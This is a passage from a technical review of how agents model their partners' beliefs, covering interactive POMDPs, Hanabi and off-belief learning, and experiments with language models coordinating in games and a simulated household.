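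Each game is a single round, so the players can't learn each other's habits. Each model plays only with a copy of itself, but Rocca and colleagues plan to test pairs of different models and pairs of people. The human pairs would show whether people who know nothing about each other do settle on "bicycle", and how often they match.

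## Predicting partners over repeated interaction

Agents that work together repeatedly can learn from each other's past actions, but what each of them knows also keeps changing. A partner may come back into the room, read a message or undo someone else's work, and each time, an agent predicting her actions has to update its estimate of what she knows or believes.

### Planning with a model of the partner

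The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a standard way to describe one agent acting under uncertainty. It lists the possible states of the world, the agent's actions and their effects, the observations the agent might receive in each state, and the rewards. The agent can't see the state directly, so it assigns a probability to each possible state and updates these probabilities after every action and observation.

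In the tiger game, a common example, an agent faces two doors. One hides a prize worth 10 points, and the other hides a tiger that loses the agent 100. The agent can open a door or give up 1 point to listen, and it hears the growl from the correct side 85% of the time. On its last turn, it should open a door only if it is at least 90% sure that the tiger is behind the other one, because at 90% the expected score is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, the same as listening. One growl makes it only 85% sure, but two from the same side make it 97% sure.

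Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, which first appeared in 2005, add another agent to the game. Whenever either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side, and any growls heard before then are worthless. An agent could treat this interference as noise that occurs at a fixed rate. In an interactive POMDP, it instead estimates the state of the world, s, together with a model of the other agent, m. The model can be as simple as a fixed habit, or it can include the other agent's beliefs, preferences and abilities. Call the agent doing the modelling i and the other agent j. After each turn, i updates its probabilities with

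b′(s′, m′) ∝ Σ b(s, m) × P(aⱼ | m) × P(s′ | s, aᵢ, aⱼ) × P(oᵢ | s′, aᵢ, aⱼ) × P(m′ | m, s′, aᵢ, aⱼ)

The sum covers every earlier combination of s and m and every action j might have taken. From left to right, the terms give i's earlier probability, how likely j was to act that way, how likely the world was to change from s to s′, how likely i was to make the observation it made, and how likely j's model was to change from m to m′. Calculating the last term requires tracking j's beliefs, because i has to work out what j would have noticed and concluded from it.

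Suppose agents i and j don't know where the tiger is, both listen, and i hears a growl from the left. Agent i is now 85% sure that the tiger is on the left, but only about 75% sure that j thinks so too, since j may have misheard (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745).

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi calculated how much an agent gains by modelling the other agent rather than treating it as noise. With one turn left, it gains nothing. With two, it gains by accounting for how many turns the other agent has left. With three or more, it also gains by tracking the other agent's beliefs. In their three-turn example, the other agent always has an 80% chance of listening and a 10% chance of opening each door under the noise model. Under the interactive model, the chance of listening is almost 97% after one turn, so the agent can rely more on the growls it has heard. These gains assume that the agent's model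 of the other agent is right.

### Why deeper models cost more

The other agent may be modelling the first agent too, so the models can nest. A level-0 agent treats others as noise. A level-1 agent considers which level-0 models might describe its partner, a level-2 agent considers level-1 models, and so on. If an agent considers M models at each level, planning at level l means solving on the order of Mˡ POMDPs. With ten models per level, that means about 10 POMDPs at level 1 and 1,000 at level 3, each of which is hard to solve exactly.

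*Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) explains that inferring a partner's beliefs and planning one's own actions depend on each other. To infer what a partner believes from her actions, an agent has to work out what she would plan under each possible belief. It also has to work out how its own actions would change her beliefs when it plans what to do.

Reasoning more deeply about a partner doesn't guarantee a better prediction. An agent that stops at level 2 may fail to predict one that reasons at level 3. Modelling without limit doesn't solve this, because the agent would have to model its partner's model of itself, and so on.

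*Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) reduces computation by predicting the partner's actions as if the partner could see the true state of the world. Planning then takes polynomial time, which grows far more slowly than Mˡ. This works well when the partner's senses are good. But, much like a facts-only predictor, it leaves out the mistaken beliefs that a belief tracker would record.

### Hanabi and one's own hidden cards

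In the cooperative card game Hanabi, two to five players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees every hand but their own. The 50 cards come in five colours and are numbered 1 to 5. The team tries to build a pile in each colour, in order from 1 to 5, for a perfect score of 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared tokens to give a hint, which tells a partner which of her cards have a certain colour or number. Discarding earns back a token, and playing a card that doesn't fit loses the team one of its three lives.

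Suppose the red pile has reached 2, and Ines can see that Omar holds a red 3. Telling him "red" wastes a token if he already knows the card's colour, so she has to remember what he knows about each of his cards. She also has to track what she doesn't know about her own cards, since a careless guess may lose a life. Omar can see her cards, so she can learn about them from what he does. Here Omar knows something that Ines doesn't, which makes this a case of egocentric ignorance. An observer in her position who was limited to awareness relations couldn't represent Omar as knowing what she holds.

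Hints are always true, so they can give a player a false belief only if the player reads into them more than their literal meaning. Suppose the only red cards Omar can see are the 1 and 2 on the pile. The other eight are in his hand or the deck, and only the two 3s among them are playable. If Ines tells him that a card in his hand is red, it has a 25% chance of being playable. If they share a convention of naming a colour only when the card is playable, the chance is 100%. But if only Omar follows this convention, he may confidently play the wrong card, and Ines can foresee this only by tracking what he believes.

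### Off-belief learning

Many researchers train Hanabi agents through self-play, in which an agent plays with copies of itself. The copies can settle on any convention that works, and agents from another training run may settle on a different one. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) propose a way to avoid this. Their agent interprets earlier moves as if everyone had followed a fixed policy, π₀, and plans as if everyone will follow the policy it is now learning, π₁.

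At level 1, the agent assumes that earlier moves came from π₀, which chooses moves at random. A random partner isn't trying to convey anything, so Omar would conclude only that his card is red from the hint "red", and would give it a 25% chance of being playable. At level 2, the agent assumes that earlier moves came from a level-1 player, so it can infer something from which hint a partner chose. In theory, each level has only one solution, so agents trained separately should still understand each other.

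In one small game, Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light as a signal, give up 5 points to let Bob see the pet, or quit for 1 point. Self-play agents learned to use the light, but some pairs learned that "on" meant a cat and others that it meant a dog. When Hu and colleagues paired agents from different runs, about half the pairs scored 10 and the rest −10. Level-1 agents instead gave up 5 points to show Bob the pet, and scored 5 with every partner.

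The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi. Clone Bot imitates how people play on an online platform. Colour Bot relies mainly on colour hints, and Rank Bot on number hints. SAD is an earlier self-play agent. Other-Play trains agents not to depend on arbitrary choices, such as treating one colour as special. K-level reasoning trains each agent to respond as well as possible to the agent one level below it.

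| Method | With itself | With another training run | With Clone Bot | With Colour Bot | With Rank Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 24.0 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 7.3 |
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 21.8 | 8.6 | 4.1 | 22.8 |
| K-level reasoning | 17.0 | 17.2 | 13.0 | 12.4 | 14.8 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 13.6 | 13.2 | 10.8 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.4 | 23.2 | 16.0 | 18.7 | 16.0 |
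| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 16.8 | 21.8 | 14.5 |

SAD played almost perfectly with itself but terribly with almost everyone else, so a high self-play score is little evidence of how well an agent understands new partners. Off-belief learning did much better with unfamiliar partners. With Clone Bot, level 1 of off-belief learning had a small lead over k-level reasoning that was well within the margin of error, but the higher levels had a clearer advantage. Other-Play's high score with Rank Bot is unsurprising, because Rank Bot was trained with Other-Play.

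Higher-level off-belief agents did better with some partners but not others. With Rank Bot, level 4 did slightly worse than level 2, and in three-player games with Clone Bot, level 2 did best. Off-belief agents also can't learn a partner's conventions during a game, which people often do.

Clone Bot is only a stand-in for people. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) introduces stronger stand-ins, trained on more than 100,000 human games, and releases 3,079 games for other researchers. *The Convention Gap* (2026) compares human–AI play with an exact calculation of what a player could learn from the literal content of hints. It also describes a 2019 study by Liang and colleagues in which 41% of participants thought an agent was human when it considered what hints implied, compared with 24% for a simpler agent. But an agent that seems human doesn't necessarily score well, and good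 results among AI agents don't reliably predict how well they will play with people.

### Language models at Hanabi

In 2023, Agashe and colleagues first released LLM-Coordination, an early attempt to have language models play Hanabi. They added one step in which the model reasoned about its partner's state of mind and another in which it checked its answer to avoid fatal mistakes.

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 newer models, each in teams of two to five copies of itself. In the basic version, the models saw the current state of the game and what each player had learned directly from hints. Without the information about other players, models often gave hints that their partners didn't need. A richer version also listed what each card could still be, gave strategic advice and told the models to calculate probabilities.

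In the richer version, most models that write a reasoning trace improved, while every model without one, except Mistral Medium 3, got worse. The richer version made several changes at once, so Ramesh and colleagues also tested the changes separately, using Grok-3-mini in ten runs of one five-player game. Removing the list of possible cards from an earlier research team's prompt raised the average score from 14.5 to 15.4. With a prompt that included the list and told the model to use it to calculate probabilities, the model averaged 16.1. The differences are small for ten runs, but they suggest that giving a model information about what its partners could know doesn't help much unless the model uses it.

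In a third version, four of the best models had to keep their own notes on what every player knew and carry them from turn to turn. Compared with the richer version, o3's average score fell by about 1.2 points, Grok-3-mini's by 2.1, and both o4-mini's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.7. Errors in tracking what others knew probably caused part of the drop, but the models also had more to write and lost track of other parts of the game.

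The best models averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced people. The models were also scored more leniently than Hu and colleagues' agents, which got zero if they lost all their lives, while the models kept their points. None of these models dates from 2026, so current ones may do better.

When Ramesh and colleagues put one Grok-3-mini player in teams of o4-mini players, the mixed teams scored between all-Grok-3-mini and all-o4-mini teams. Their scores did not drop sharply, as SAD's did with unfamiliar partners. This may be because the two language models share conventions from their training texts, but a single pairing can't show how well models in general understand new partners.

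### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

*Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) argues that most theory-of-mind tests for language models leave out the ability that matters most in repeated interaction. It distinguishes literal theory of mind, which is predicting what others will do, from functional theory of mind, which is responding sensibly to their behavior. In rock-paper-scissors, a player might predict that an opponent will always choose rock and still not always choose paper. Riemer and colleagues found that many open models predicted their partners well but had trouble adapting to them, even when the partners used extremely simple strategies.

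This failure is similar to when a model can say that Mary doesn't know about the mould but can't predict what she will do, except that it comes one step later. The model has already predicted the action but fails to choose a good reply, so a test that scores only the prediction would miss the failure.

Reasoning more deeply about a partner can also lead to a worse response. Suppose two people reach a narrow doorway. If each expects the other to walk through, they both wait. If each reasons one step further and expects the other to wait, they both walk and collide. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) examines this problem in teams of language models. It notes that deeper reasoning has not always helped, and argues that how deeply an agent reasons has to fit how deeply its partner does.

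### A household experiment in which prediction hurt

*Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether predicting a partner improves teamwork. Two copies of a language model controlled a robot and a simulated human in a virtual house, where they did jobs such as moving plates to the kitchen. They couldn't message each other, and each saw only what was in view, so each could miss changes the other made.

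Depending on the condition, agents in the same room could see what the other was doing, share what they knew about where objects were, do both, or do neither. In half of the conditions, the model also had to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 tasks that each team completed, first without prediction and then with it.

| Information when in the same room | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | DeepSeek V3.2 |
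|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60.9 → 55.0 | 76.0 → 72.9 | 80.4 → 76.0 | 82.3 → 75.2 |
| Object locations | 54.3 → 56.2 | 76.9 → 72.1 | 79.9 → 75.8 | 82.2 → 75.6 |
| Partner's activity | 58.8 → 56.6 | 76.2 → 72.5 | 81.2 → 79.1 | 83.6 → 78.4 |
| Both | 62.3 → 57.2 | 77.5 → 72.8 | 81.1 → 78.6 | 82.4 → 80.0 |

Prediction lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance could explain small differences, but it is unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern. Seeing the partner's activity reduced unnecessary work for every model. For DeepSeek, it fell from 38% to 28% of actions. Sharing object locations made Gemini's and DeepSeek's teams about a quarter faster, but hardly changed how often they succeeded.

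The predictions were often wrong, and many that looked right only described what the partner was already doing. When the researchers counted only predictions of the partner's next action, the best model got even the type of action right only about 35% of the time. Giving the two Llama models complete information about the house raised the best figure to about 46%.

Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that agents left jobs undone because they wrongly expected their partner to do them. Let F be the loss if nobody does a job, D the loss if both do it, and p the probability that the partner will do it. An agent should leave the job to its partner only if

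p > F / (F + D)

If an undone job is three times as bad as a duplicated one, p has to be above 75%. An agent that predicts one likely action and treats it as certain will leave too many jobs undone. DeepSeek's results fit this explanation, since its losses from prediction shrank as its predictions became more accurate. But the prediction instructions also made the prompt longer and added a list of the partner's possible actions, and either change might have affected the results.

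Sharing object locations without showing the partner's activity hurt the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model received information that objects had moved but not who had moved them, so it may have been unable to connect the changes to its partner's work. Even with complete information about objects, the Llama teams still did most of their unnecessary work, so that information was not enough for them to coordinate.

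The experiment tested whether predicting a partner's actions helps, but did not measure what the agents thought their partner believed. An agent could have predicted badly because it didn't realise that its partner had missed a change, or because it knew what the partner believed but not which job the partner would do next. An experiment with two language models also doesn't show how a robot would work with a person. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites a study by Riedl and Weidmann for the claim that theory of mind matters in human–AI interaction too, but there is much less evidence from human–AI teams than from simulated ones.

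### Habits or beliefs

To predict a stable partner, an agent may need only a record of the partner's past choices. A simple method called fictitious play assumes that the partner chooses each action with a fixed probability and estimates that probability from that record. Suppose the partner in the key scene has opened box A on each of n mornings. An observer that initially considered the three boxes equally likely would give A a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 3). After 17 mornings, the observer would match the belief tracker's forecast of 0.9 without considering what the partner saw.

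Counting works until her information changes. If she watches someone move the key to B, she will open B, but the counting observer still expects A. It would take another 17 mornings for B to seem as likely as A. Giving recent mornings more weight would speed this up, but the observer would still be wrong the first time. It also has no record to use with a new partner.

The table gives the loss in nats for each observer, using the same illustrative probabilities as before. In every case the partner sees the key go into A, and someone later moves it to B.

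| Partner | Counts past choices | Tracks knowledge only | Tracks beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, sees the move | 3.00 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Familiar, misses the move | 0.11 | 1.10 | 0.11 |
| New, sees the move | 1.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| New, misses the move | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.11 |

Tracking beliefs is therefore most useful when a new partner has missed a change. When a familiar partner misses one, the observer can predict correctly from the partner's habits alone. These figures again assume that the observer knows what the partner saw.

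A system can also learn to predict actions based on outdated views without being designed to record beliefs. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz et al., 2018) trained a neural network to watch simple artificial agents move around a grid and predict their next moves. One part of the network summarised an agent's behaviour in earlier episodes, and another summarised its behaviour so far in the current one. When an object moved while out of an agent's sight, the network could predict that the agent would still head for the old location. The network may have learned something like a belief, or only a rule about where agents go after losing sight of an object.

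The experiments with language models and Hanabi agents test parts of this argument. Results from the tiger game support tracking beliefs when information changes, but the experiment compares this only with a fixed noise level, not with an observer that learns habits. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports an early study by Osawa in which simulated players that tried to recognise their partner's intentions did better than players with fixed strategies. Results from off-belief learning show that interpreting moves cautiously helps with new partners, but the agents don't learn from a partner's behaviour during a game. In the household experiment, information changed out of sight, but each agent always worked with a copy of the same model.

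A more direct test would vary both how familiar the partner is and whether she sees the changes, as in the table. It would give the same observations to agents that count past choices, agents that track knowledge and agents that track beliefs. It would then compare how well each team does, because Riemer and colleagues' results show that an agent can predict its partner correctly and still respond badly.
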